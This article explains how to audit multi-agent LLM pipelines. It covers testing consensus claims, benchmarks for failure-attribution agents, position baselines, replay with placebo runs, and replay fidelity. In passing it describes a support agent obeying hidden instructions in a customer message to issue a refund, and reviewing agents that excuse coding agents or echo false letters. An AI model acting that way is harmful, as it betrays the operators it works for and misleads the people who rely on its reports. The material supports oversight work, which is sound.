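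In one exchange, two agents discussed the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Both completely disagreed with it at the start. One agent challenged two of the other's reasons, and the other accepted both corrections. The transcript reads like successful persuasion, but neither agent changed its answer. Agents may change their minds more often on questions of fact, which Qian did not test.

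### How to test a reported consensus

Suppose the marketplace replaces its counting script with a discussion. At first, checker 1 recommends a refund and checkers 2 and 3 recommend refusal. After the discussion, all three recommend refusal, and the marketplace writes in its letter, "Our reviewers weighed the evidence and agreed." An auditor can test this claim in four steps.

1. *Compare the answers before and after.* The software should record each agent's recommendation and grounds before it sees anyone else's. Here the first answers already favored refusal by two to one, so a simple count would have given the same result. The discussion can have changed only checker 1's recommendation and the wording of the letter.

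2. *Ask again without the discussion.* The auditor gives checker 1 the same file several times with no messages from the others. If it often switches to refusal anyway, the messages may not have caused the switch.

3. *Remove or shuffle the messages.* The auditor restores the run to the point before the discussion and changes what checker 1 reads. One version contains only the others' recommendations, another only their reasons, and a third neutral filler of the same length. A further version shuffles the messages, so that checker 1 reads reasons from a different refund case.

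4. *Hide or swap the roles.* If checker 2 has the title "senior fraud specialist", the auditor removes the title or gives it to checker 1 and leaves every argument unchanged. Such labels can have large effects. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, presenting another agent's text as the reader's own earlier answer shifted the reader's preference at least 39 times as much as moving the text to another place in the prompt. A stated record of accuracy also had more influence than the title of professor.

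Outputs vary between runs, so the auditor needs several repetitions of each version, including one with nothing changed. The results then point to different causes:

| What produced the conclusion | What the tests should show |
|---|---|
| Argument | The conclusion depends on a particular reason or piece of evidence, and survives when the auditor hides the roles and the count |
| Counting | The conclusion matches the first majority, and stays the same without the reasons but changes with the number of agents on each side |
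| Rank | The conclusion moves with the title when the auditor gives it to another agent |

More than one of these causes can contribute to the same conclusion. If the pipeline did not store the agents' first answers, the auditor should mark the claim that discussion produced the consensus as unresolved, because the final agreement doesn't show how the agents reached it.

A reviewing agent that has only read the transcript should not overrule the majority either. Shu cites a test by He and others in which a language model read complete debates and decided when to overturn the result. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct. Shu recommends running outside checks before agents see one another's answers, while their disagreements still show where to look. In the refund pipeline, if the agents disagree about lateness, the system should recheck the courier's record before the discussion starts.

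### Report the count and the dissent

The summarizing agent's instructions should require every report of a group's conclusion to include the vote counts before and after discussion, each dissent with its grounds, and the rule that settled the result. The first count matters even when the panel ends up unanimous, because earlier dissent may have disappeared by then. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend showing doctors the distribution of votes, the reasons for dissent, changes between rounds and any unresolved contradictions.

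Under this rule, the report on the ventricles might read: "Two of three agents judged the ventricles normal. The radiology agent judged them enlarged. The system followed the majority and did not check the scan again." A doctor who reads this knows what the agents disagreed about and can settle it by looking at the scan.

The refund letter could be equally plain: "Two of our three checks were against a refund before discussion, and all three were afterwards. The first check originally found that the seller posted your parcel late." This gives the customer a ground for appeal that they would have missed if the letter had said only that the checks "agreed". Ordinary software should fill in the counts and copy the dissent from the stored answers, because a summarizing agent that writes them from memory could get them wrong too.

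## Test the explaining agent where the true cause is known

Auditors with many runs to check will want a reviewing agent to do part of the work, so they need to know how often its verdicts are right. They can't learn this from everyday use, because when the agent blames checker 2 for a refusal and nobody knows the true cause, a wrong verdict looks the same as a right one. They can measure it by giving the agent runs whose cause is already known, including some with several causes and some in which no agent was at fault. They can test a summarizing agent the same way, because its letter also names a cause.

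### What benchmark scores measure

Researchers have built collections of labeled failures for this purpose, including TraceElephant and the older Who&When. Du and Chen report that when Who&When came out in 2025, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of its runs and the right step in 14.2%.

Recent models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on the two parts of Who&When, one with short runs that average nine steps and one with long runs that average 29.

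| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which implies a test set of 28 runs. The best model therefore found the step containing the mistake in only four more long runs than the worst. The difference in accuracy between naming the agent and finding the step is larger. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs but found the right step in only about a third.

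A model's written answers may understate what it has picked up from a trace. Zheng and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find the mistaken step. On the short runs, a probe on the small model Qwen 7B found the step 48% of the time, compared with at most 14% for the model's own answers. Some of this advantage may come from training on labeled runs, since the probes could have learned where the labels tend to fall. Auditors also can't use probes on a model whose internal activity they can't see.

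Splitting the work into stages can also improve the verdict. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings. A second agent overlooked an entry when comparing two rankings, and a later step reported five films in common instead of six. DeFA followed this chain and identified the comparison as the decisive step, as the human annotators had.

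The next table compares DeFA with a single prompt that contains the whole trace. The ranges cover three recent models.

| Right step | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% |

The second collection, *Who&When Pro* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs, of which Deng and colleagues used 300. Its builders replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then planted an error, so they knew where the failure started without asking annotators.

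Surprisingly, the same prompt and models score about 16% on Who&When and 70% on the other collection. Near misses account for part of the difference. If an answer one step away from the label also counts as correct, the Who&When score rises to between 46% and 47%. In those cases, the models may have numbered the steps differently or blamed the neighboring step.

Planted errors also seem easier to find than natural ones. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested one judging model on both kinds of failure from the same agent system, Magentic-One. The model found the labeled step in 24% of the natural failures and 79% of the planted ones. The planted runs were often short, but the model still found the step in 53% of those with more than seven agent steps. The paper's own method, which checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received, raised the overall rates to 31% for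 natural failures and 81% for planted ones.

A likely reason is that a planted error interrupts a run that was going well, whereas a natural failure can contain several mistakes, only one of which is labeled. Similarly, In and colleagues argue that limitations of the earlier benchmarks largely explain the poor scores. An auditor should therefore expect a reviewing agent to do worse on real complaints than on planted errors.

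Planting can also leave clues. Magentic-One keeps a log of its orchestrator's instructions. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs that Guo and colleagues took from Who&When Pro, the planted step was the only one whose text differed from this log, so a few lines of code could have found it without understanding the failure. In runs from two other systems, a stored field recorded whether each step was planted. Guo and colleagues removed these fields before testing, and anyone who builds a test set needs to look for similar ones.

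### A rule that always names the last step

A method can also score well by exploiting a pattern in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step of a run without reading the run. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and the final state of a database shows whether it succeeded. In three sets of runs where the agent had mostly failed by giving up, the rule matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the runs, scored lower on all three.

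The rule succeeds because of how the researchers defined the labels. They looked for a decisive step, meaning the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Canceling a booking that the agent can't restore is one example. They checked 596 failures this way, and replay verified a decisive step in only 66 (11%). Most of the others were *omissions*, in which the agent stopped while success was still possible. No step in an omission makes success impossible, so by convention the label goes where the agent gave up, which is normally at or near the end.

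These omissions are not evidence of shared causation, because each τ-bench run had only one agent working for the customer. No step was decisive because the agent could have recovered at any point. In the purchase that ten safety margins pushed over the limit, by contrast, every agent acted and their actions added up to the rejection. An auditor who finds no decisive step has to determine which of these happened, because an omission needs a rule about finishing the job and the ten margins need a rule about adding them.

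The 11% also doesn't apply to other pipelines. With the same model, the share of failures with a verified decisive step was 36% in the airline runs and 2% in the retail runs. In a newer version of the benchmark with a different model, it reached 87% for telephone support. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a verified step, the labeled steps shifted to the middle of the run and the last-step rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

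Some low scores for reviewing agents came from a disagreement about what counts as the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. It still trailed the last-step rule on both sets, but much of its apparent misreading had come from using a different definition. An auditor should put the definition in the reviewing agent's instructions before testing it.

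Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction for position that needs only the labels and the verdicts:

1. Score three rules that read nothing and always name the first, the middle or the last step. For comparison, also calculate the score of random guessing, which is the average of 1/*n* over runs of *n* steps.

2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs, measure it on the other half, and average over many such splits. This avoids choosing a rule on the same runs that measure it.

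3. Subtract the best rule's accuracy from the reviewing agent's:

   lift = accuracy of the reviewing agent − accuracy of the best position rule

   Calculate the uncertainty too, by resampling the runs and testing whether chance could explain the difference.

4. When comparing several agents or sets of runs, adjust for the number of comparisons, since one of many will look good by luck.

Suppose a reviewing agent finds the labeled step in 26 of 40 test runs, or 65%. If the labeled step is the last one in 24 of the 40 runs, a rule that always picks the last step scores 60%, and the agent beats it by only five points, or two runs. If the auditor had spread the planted errors evenly across the positions in ten-step runs, a rule that always picks the same position would score about 10%, and the same 65% would be strong evidence that the agent had read the traces.

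Naagarajan and Streif made 30 such comparisons, and only six showed a reliable gain, all on mathematical solutions and none on agents' runs. But several published methods beat the position rules on Who&When, so the correction doesn't imply that every method is guessing. On Who&When's short runs, the best published method reached 52%, compared with 16% for always naming the first step. The recent models that Zheng and colleagues tested also score well above that baseline.

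### Shared causes

A benchmark with one label per run can't test whether a reviewing agent recognizes a joint cause. To test their auditing system, Audita, Du and Chen therefore built cases in which several agents could share responsibility. One set of cases came from a pipeline that solves school mathematics problems. A planner sets up the problem, three solvers work on it in parallel, an aggregator combines their answers and a verifier checks the result. The aggregator has a declared duty to give the answer that a stated rule produces from the solvers' answers.

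Du and Chen generated three sets of 480 runs, planted faults and used replay to verify the causes. A solver and the aggregator had jointly caused nearly all the bad outcomes, although Du and Chen had predicted that few incidents with a single planted fault would have a joint cause. They report the share as 95% to 98%, but their counts (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91% to 98%.

This finding depends on counting the aggregator's failure to stop an error as a cause. Suppose one solver is wrong, the other two are right, and the aggregator passes on the wrong answer although its rule was to take the majority. The pipeline would have been right if either the solver had been right or the aggregator had followed its rule, so both failures are but-for causes. Someone who counts only the agent that introduced the error would blame only the solver. Both accounts fit the facts, but only the one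 that includes the aggregator leads a developer to repair it, which would also stop later errors by a single solver.

Du and Chen see the same pattern in Who&When. In 58.7% of its runs, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label named a different agent. Du and Chen identified the silent agents by role, which doesn't show that each had enough information to catch the error. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often the labels omit a possible cause than an actual one.

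To score each method on the mathematics runs, Du and Chen measured how far its division of responsibility was from the correct one, with 0 as a perfect match:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answer to the problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, without it | 0.159 |

Audita did best, but the comparison favors it. The correct division of responsibility was based on the same graded measure that Audita calculates and took duties into account in the same way. A method that can name only one agent will also lose points when two share the cause. Audita's advantage disappeared when it could not re-run anything. On the stored traces of Who&When, a reduced version named the right agent in 41% of runs, while a language model did so in 41% to 51%, depending on which of three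 procedures it used.

Like any method, Audita also depends on a complete trace. Du and Chen include a pair of simulated robot incidents with identical transcripts. In one, two commands took effect, and either was enough to cause the accident. In the other, a safety lock stopped the second command from reaching its machine. Because of this observability gap, a reviewing agent that reads only the transcript is bound to be wrong about one of them.

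### Accidents with no culprit

The robot incidents come from a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated cases, whose structures Du and Chen based largely on public accident records. They included 300 cases in which an event in the environment caused the harm and no agent contributed. A language model judged these cases using the same three procedures, with a neutral prompt that offered "NONE" as an answer. The model named an agent in every run, whereas Audita never did.

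The same models handled simple cases with one obvious culprit well, so an auditor who tested only those would have found nothing wrong. Suppose that in actual use, 30 of every 100 refund complaints come from runs in which every agent did its job. The courier may have supplied a wrong date, or the refusal may have been correct. A reviewing agent that always blames an agent will make 30 false accusations, however well it scores on planted errors. Developers may then change instructions that were working.

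The list of candidates matters here too, as it did in Sharma's payment system. In another 74 cases, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because a supervisor had not ordered a halt. Every command the agents issued followed the rules. When the list left out the supervisor, the language models blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs.

Du and Chen relied mainly on Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, so their 100% rate doesn't show what current models would do. The current models in Zheng and colleagues' study find mistakes far more often, but every run in Who&When has a labeled mistake. Their scores therefore don't show whether these models would clear every agent when none was at fault. The newest methods, DeFA and BLADE, both finish by choosing the most likely step from a list, so they will return a step even when no agent was at fault, unless someone adds an option for no fault.

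Naagarajan and Streif found a related bias when they asked Mistral-Small-24B whether each run had failed. It answered yes for 99% of the 660 runs. Since 64 of those runs had succeeded, it must have labeled most of the successful runs as failures. A successful run can end with the same polite handoff to a human as a failed one.

Reviewing agents can also be too lenient. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined failures on a software engineering benchmark, where either the coding agent or a badly designed task might be to blame. The weaker models too often blamed the task and wrote plausible defenses of the agent. In the best setup, GPT-5.2 Codex could run code and tests itself, and its agreement with human annotators was 0.833 (1 is perfect), close to the 0.929 among the annotators. Running code did not help every model equally. A model that always excuses the agent would score well on a test made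 up only of cases where no agent was at fault, so an auditor also needs cases where one was.

### Explanations checked against exact answers

Human labels are opinions, but in a small enough system, software can calculate the answer. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses *model checking*, in which a program works through every possible state of a system and computes, for example, the exact chance of reaching a goal from each one. The paper's seven systems include a slippery grid with holes, a job-scheduling task and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river.

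Researchers asked three language models about the facts on which an explanation of a decision would rest: which action is best in a given position, which of two positions is safer, and whether a group of positions contains a dead end. These facts matter because an explanation such as "the agent turned left because going right was dangerous" is unsound if going right was safe.

| Model | Correct answers on difficult cases |
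|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random answers | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

The smallest model did worse than chance because Gross and Spieker chose cases likely to mislead, such as two options of almost equal value. On randomly chosen cases it scored 55%, against 54% for random answers. The best model's average also combines very different scores on different systems. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river puzzle, a famous problem whose solution it may have memorized, but only 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%. An auditor who tests a reviewing agent on well-known puzzles will learn little about how it handles refunds.

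Passing this test is necessary for a good explanation but not enough. A model may know that going right was dangerous and still wrongly conclude that the agent turned left because of the danger. Du and Chen's cases test the causal claim, while Gross and Spieker's test the facts that go into it, and a reviewing agent can fail either test while passing the other.

One part of the refund pipeline is small enough to test in the same way. Three checkers each make two yes-or-no judgments, giving 64 possible sets of judgments, which a short program can go through in full. If every checker applies the marketplace's rule correctly, 54 of the 64 sets end in refusal. In 27 of these, two checkers recommend refusal, and both recommendations are but-for causes. In the other 27, all three recommend refusal, and no single recommendation is a but-for cause. A reviewing agent that says one checker's recommendation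 alone decided the outcome is therefore wrong in all 54 cases, and an auditor can establish this without expert labels.

### A test set for the refund pipeline

An auditor can build a useful test set from stored runs in a few days, with the pipeline's developers to help. It needs five kinds of case:

| Case | How to build it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cause | Take a run that correctly ended in a refund, replace the courier's record with another parcel's, and let the agents continue to a refusal | The step that fetched the wrong record |
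| Joint cause | Use the six judgments that led checkers 2 and 3 to refuse on different grounds | Both recommendations together, under the counting rule |
| No cause | Use a correct refusal, or a run in which the courier supplied a wrong date that no agent could have noticed | No agent at fault |
| Outcome hidden | Remove everything that shows how a borderline claim turned out | The same judgment of each earlier step as with the outcome shown |
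| Outcome reversed | Keep the trace but say that the claim turned out the other way | The same judgment of each earlier step again |

Before adding a planted cause to the set, the auditor should restore the correct record and confirm that the checkers then approve the refund, because they might have refused it for some other reason. Planted errors should fall early, in the middle and late in about equal numbers, so that guessing by position doesn't score well. File names, timestamps and version numbers can give away the edited step, so the auditor should make them look consistent throughout the run.

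For the two cases about outcomes, suppose an intake agent notes that a tracking number looks odd, the checkers approve the refund, and a later entry records that the claim was fraudulent. In a second version, the later entry records that the claim was genuine, and a third version has no later entry. The auditor asks the reviewing agent whether each step was reasonable given what the agent had at the time. If the reviewing agent calls the note "a clear warning sign" only in the fraud version, it is judging the step by the outcome, as people tend to do. The versions should differ only in facts that came to light after the run. Changing a refusal to a refund without changing the checkers' votes would create an impossible trace, and the reviewing agent should then report the contradiction.

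The instructions should define what counts as a cause and allow four kinds of answer: one agent or step, several together, none, and "can't be determined from the trace". The candidates should include scripts, outside data and any agent that should have acted but did nothing. To test the fourth answer, the auditor can remove the log entry that distinguishes two possible causes and check whether the agent still names one with confidence, which would mean it is guessing.

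The auditor should also run each case twice, once with the trace alone and once with the summarizing agent's letter attached. In some cases the letter should give a well-written but false reason. If adding the letter moves the verdict toward that reason, the reviewing agent is repeating the account it is supposed to check. The auditor can then withhold the letter until the reviewing agent has given its own verdict.

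Thirty cases of each kind are enough to expose a serious weakness but not to prove reliability. If a reviewing agent makes no false accusations in 30 no-cause cases, its true false-accusation rate could still be nearly 10%, because an agent with that rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none in 30 cases. In general, after *n* cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. Running one case ten times shows how consistent the agent is but doesn't count as ten cases. The test set should also include some past failures whose cause the developers have confirmed by a repair, since natural errors are harder to find than planted ones.

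The auditor should report the results for each kind of case separately. In a set with 80 planted causes and 20 no-cause cases, an agent that finds every planted cause but also blames a step in every no-cause case scores 80% overall, even though it gets all the no-cause cases wrong. The results apply only to the model version and instructions tested, so the auditor should repeat the test if either changes.

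A reviewing agent that fails some of these cases can still save work. On Who&When, DeFA's answer was within three steps of the label in about 70% of runs, which gives a person a reasonable place to start reading. If the agent does well on planted causes but badly on no-cause cases, the auditor can use it to suggest which steps to examine and have a person decide whether any agent was at fault.

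## Re-run the pipeline to test the stated cause

A reviewing agent can only give an opinion about a new case, even if it has done well on test cases. The auditor can test that opinion, or the reason given in a customer's letter, with *replay*, which means restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agents continue.

Because outputs vary between runs, the auditor also needs *placebo runs*, which replay the pipeline from the same point with nothing changed. They show how often the same outcome recurs.

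### How to run the test

1. *Turn the account into a prediction.* If the pipeline refused because of X, refusals should become rarer without X. The auditor writes down the change and the expected result before running anything, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

2. *Restore the run* to just before X could have had an effect. This means restoring the files, databases, model version and settings as well as the messages.

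3. *Disconnect the pipeline from the outside world.* Refunds and emails must go to copies of the real systems, or the test will pay customers twice.

4. *Change X and nothing else.*

5. *Let the agents continue* without help until the run ends, and repeat this many times.

6. *Do the same number of placebo runs* from the same point.

7. *Subtract:*

   effect = share of placebo runs with the outcome − share of changed runs with the outcome

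### The refund case replayed

In the refund run, checker 2 found that the seller was not at fault, checker 3 found that the parcel was on time, and the count went two to one against the customer. Suppose the auditor has since shown that both findings were wrong, and has been given three explanations for the refusal. The reason stated in the letter is that the parcel was on time. The reviewing agent's output attributes the refusal to checker 2. A support manager suspects that the customer's long history of complaints made the checkers strict.

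The auditor restores the run to the moment when all three checkers have the file and none has answered. In the placebo runs, each checker judges the file afresh. To correct a finding, the software overwrites it before that checker makes its recommendation. With invented numbers, the results of 50 runs of each version might be:

| Version | Runs ending in refusal | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
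| Placebo | 44 | 88% | |
| Checker 3's finding corrected to "late" | 9 | 18% | 70 points |
| Checker 2's finding corrected to "at fault" | 10 | 20% | 68 points |
| Both findings corrected | 2 | 4% | 84 points |
| Complaint history removed | 43 | 86% | 2 points |

The manager's explanation fails because the complaint history was not the main cause of the refusal. Removing the history prevented only one refusal in 50 runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the auditor kept the history in the file but corrected both findings, only two of the 50 runs ended in refusal, so the history was not enough to cause a refusal by itself. It could still have had a small influence, since with 50 runs of each version the margin of error on each difference is roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

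An auditor should test rival explanations as well as the stated one. Correcting checker 3's finding removed most of the refusals, so the letter's explanation would pass if the auditor tested nothing else. But correcting checker 2's finding removed only one fewer, a difference too small to rank the checkers by. Each finding was a but-for cause in most runs, so an account that names only one of them is incomplete. The remaining explanation is that two checkers recommended refusal on different grounds, and the count turned their recommendations into a decision.

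Six of the 50 placebo runs ended in a refund, so the refusal was likely but not certain given the information the agents had. If only 15 runs had ended in a refusal, chance would have played a large part in the original decision, and the auditor would have to mention that in the finding.

An audit that skips the placebo can easily blame a harmless step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if any one of three proposed corrections turns the failure into a success. In the refund pipeline, 12% of runs end in a refund with no change. Three corrections that did nothing would therefore produce at least one refund about 32% of the time, and the rule would wrongly count the step as responsible. *CausalFlow* also uses a model to predict the outcome when the system can't re-run the later steps, as it did on three of its four benchmarks. That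 prediction is another account that needs testing.

### Re-running one step re-runs the later ones

An auditor with no explanation to test yet might re-run the pipeline from each step in turn and see where the outcome changes. The software described in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this by keeping every step before the chosen one as recorded, having the same model make the chosen decision again, and letting the run continue many times.

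The difficulty is that all the later steps happen again as well. Suppose a pipeline has three agents in a row. One notes the language of the customer's message, the next decides on the refund, and the last writes the letter. The deciding agent refuses this kind of request 60% of the time, and it refused in the recorded run. The results would be:

| Re-run from | Runs ending in refusal | Apparent effect |
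|---|---|---|
| Noting the language | 60% | 40 points |
| Deciding on the refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Writing the letter | 100% | 0 points |

The step that notes the language appears to matter as much as the decision step, although it has no influence on the refund. This is because re-running it also re-runs the deciding agent, which may then reach a different decision. Shah's *point-of-commitment* rule solves this by selecting the latest step whose re-running still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the example, that is the decision step.

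The rule also avoids the common mistake of treating the action that carried out a decision as the cause of the failure. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a full refund, and a support agent obeys. The agent had already decided to issue the refund when it called the refund tool.

However, re-running a step can only reveal causes that vary between runs. If the checkers always obey the standing instruction about sellers, re-running any step will produce another refusal, so every step will seem to have no effect. The auditor has to change the instruction to detect its influence. Shah's software allows such changes. Besides re-running a step, a user can force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

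The placebo comparison in the refund case avoids the problem of re-run steps because both versions start at the same point, and the later steps have the same chance to turn out differently in each.

### Causes that act together

The separate effects of correcting checker 2 and checker 3 add up to 138 points, although refusals could fall by at most 88. The two corrections prevent largely the same refusals, so adding their effects counts those refusals twice.

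Shapley values divide the total without this double counting. The calculation starts with both findings corrected, when 4% of runs end in refusal, and then switches to the checkers' own findings one at a time. If checker 3 is switched first, refusals rise by 16 points, from 4% to 20%. If it is switched second, they rise by 70 points, from 18% to 88%. Checker 3's share is the average of the two increases, 43 points. Checker 2's share, calculated the same way, is 41 points, and the two shares add up to the joint effect of 84 points.

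Shah tested this kind of estimate on an artificial system that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when re-run. The system always fails with both steps as recorded, 30% of the time with only one as recorded, and 9% of the time with neither. Re-running both steps therefore lowers the failure rate by 91 points, and each step's exact share is 45.5 points. The software estimated 44 and 45, and close to zero for a third step that had no influence. Re-running one step at a time would have given 91 and 70 points, which add up to far more than the true total of 91.

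Shah tested the method only on artificial systems of this kind, which shows that the arithmetic works but not how the method performs on real agents. The number of groups of steps doubles with each step added, so the software samples random orders of steps instead of trying every group. For a long run, an auditor should first narrow the candidate steps to a few.

### Testing a diagnosis by its results

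Replay can also test a reviewing agent. A tester can carry out the repair the agent proposes and see whether the run then succeeds, instead of comparing the agent's verdict with a human label. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this idea, using a simulated online retailer whose agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records.

Small models acting as agents attempted these tasks. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures that recurred when the agent tried again and that unchanged replays seldom repaired. A diagnosing model then read each failed run, which averaged 66 steps, and named one step and one replacement action. The software restored the retailer to its state before that step and checked that every earlier observation came out exactly as before. It then carried out the replacement, and the original agent continued alone. The score is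 called *causal repair*:

causal repair = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action and aₜ is the agent's original action. Y is 1 if a continuation completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and each sum covers k = 5 continuations. The second term is the placebo. The software deletes most free text from the replacement so the diagnosing model can't use it to pass instructions to the agent.

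The placebo was necessary. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. After they subtracted the placebo, the score was −0.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 did best with +51.3 points, and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically reliable, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model could repair, perhaps because they contained several independent mistakes, which a single replacement can't fix.

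GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when Canale and Soulis forced it to act at the last step, even though always choosing that step had matched most of the labels in some of Naagarajan and Streif's collections. Agreement with other models was also a poor guide to how well a model repaired failures. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models favored, but it ranked eighth in repairing failures.

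One failed run shows what the placebo adds. An agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43, and the task then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five in the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, but three of the five placebo runs from that step did, so the change seems to have made success less likely. The difference between the placebo results at these neighboring steps also shows how much results can vary with only five runs. Five runs per case are enough for an average over 62 failures, but an auditor with one case needs many more.

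A successful repair doesn't prove the explanation was right. Each model also wrote a short diagnosis, which the benchmark does not score. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may fix the run. Canale and Soulis accept both answers, because an operator mainly wants a repair that works. An auditor who must say where the error began needs to test both steps and report both results.

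At least one model was worse at preventing failures than at explaining them. In a second test, a supervising model watched the same runs in progress without being told how they would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but could intervene only once. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when diagnosing finished failures but +30.6 when supervising, a reliable drop of 14.5 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. Three other models showed no reliable difference between the two tasks. A company that wants a model to stop bad refunds should therefore test it at that job and not rely on how well it explains them.

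### Whether the restored run is the same run

All of this assumes the restored run behaves like the original, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue researchers rarely check. They propose a reporting standard for any claim that something in an agent's history caused its action. Under this standard, whoever makes the claim should freeze the run at a point where it can continue, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. They should also publish a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which unedited restored runs agree with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept a method validated against such experiments.

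Their experiment shows why the certificate matters. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had identical hashes but lacked the position in the random-number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. All the copies restarted from the same wrong position, so comparing them could not reveal the error. Once the software saved and restored the correct position, every restored run matched the live one.

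An auditor should therefore compare an unedited restored run with the original or with a fresh run of the recorded steps, not with a second copy. Comparing only the final results would also have missed the problem, because every run received the same final grade. The matching grades suggest that such differences are sometimes harmless. The experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how often these differences would change what an agent does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the full standard themselves.

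The standard doesn't specify how closely a restored run must match the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. They accepted a replay if the printed output, database changes and final verdict all matched. They accepted 42 replays with the original settings and 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before every step. Most of this gap came from messages about when login tokens expire. When they compared only database changes and verdicts, they accepted 66 replays with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

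Looser matching can hide differences that matter later. One run passed every check under both settings, but the two restored copies held different login tokens. When Liu and Lu ran the same short program in each copy, it added an entry to a playlist in one and got an authorization error in the other. The auditor should therefore compare everything the later steps will use and list in the certificate what was compared.

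#### Hosted models

Exact replay may be impossible when another company runs the model. The provider processes many customers' requests in groups, and tiny rounding differences between groups can change a model's output even at settings meant to remove randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model the same requests with the same random seed, none of the four comparable calls returned the same answer. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Shah also found that a local model could replay exactly when it handled one request at a time.

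Four calls are few, but an audit only needs the placebo runs to produce the outcome about as often as the original pipeline did, not to give identical outputs. Checking this takes repeated runs. Because providers update models without much notice, the auditor should alternate placebo and changed runs so that an update partway through affects both about equally. If the provider has withdrawn the model, a replay with its successor shows only what the successor would do.

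#### Changed outside conditions

Since the run, the courier may have corrected its record, the marketplace may have revised its policy, or a login may have expired. A replay that calls live services would mix these changes with the one under test, so the software should instead return the stored result of each recorded call.

A changed run may also make calls that the original never made. For example, a checker given a corrected finding may request the seller's shipping record, for which there is no stored reply. The auditor can look up what the service would have returned on the day of the original run, or have another model simulate a reply. Either way, the auditor should report how many runs depended on such replies and whether the result holds without them.

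### Edits that could not have happened

A careless edit can put an agent in a situation that no real run could produce, and its behavior then provides little evidence about the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an auditor who corrects an error in the agent's history but leaves the damage in the files. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong order, and the auditor edits the history to show the right one, but the payment database still shows the wrong refund. If the agent then behaves strangely, the contradiction between the history and the database may be the reason.

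An edit made too late can mislead the auditor in the same way. For example, the intake agent's shortened complaint kept the lookup script from fetching the seller's record. If the auditor restores the full complaint after the lookup, the record is still missing and the checkers may refuse again. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the shortened complaint didn't matter. Re-running the pipeline from before the lookup lets the correction affect every later step.

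The location of the edited text also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and others, who moved the same false claims from a model's own reasoning to messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. The model then openly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. An auditor who corrects checker 3's finding should therefore put the correction where the finding stood. If the correction arrives as a new message from a supervisor, the test also measures the supervisor's influence.

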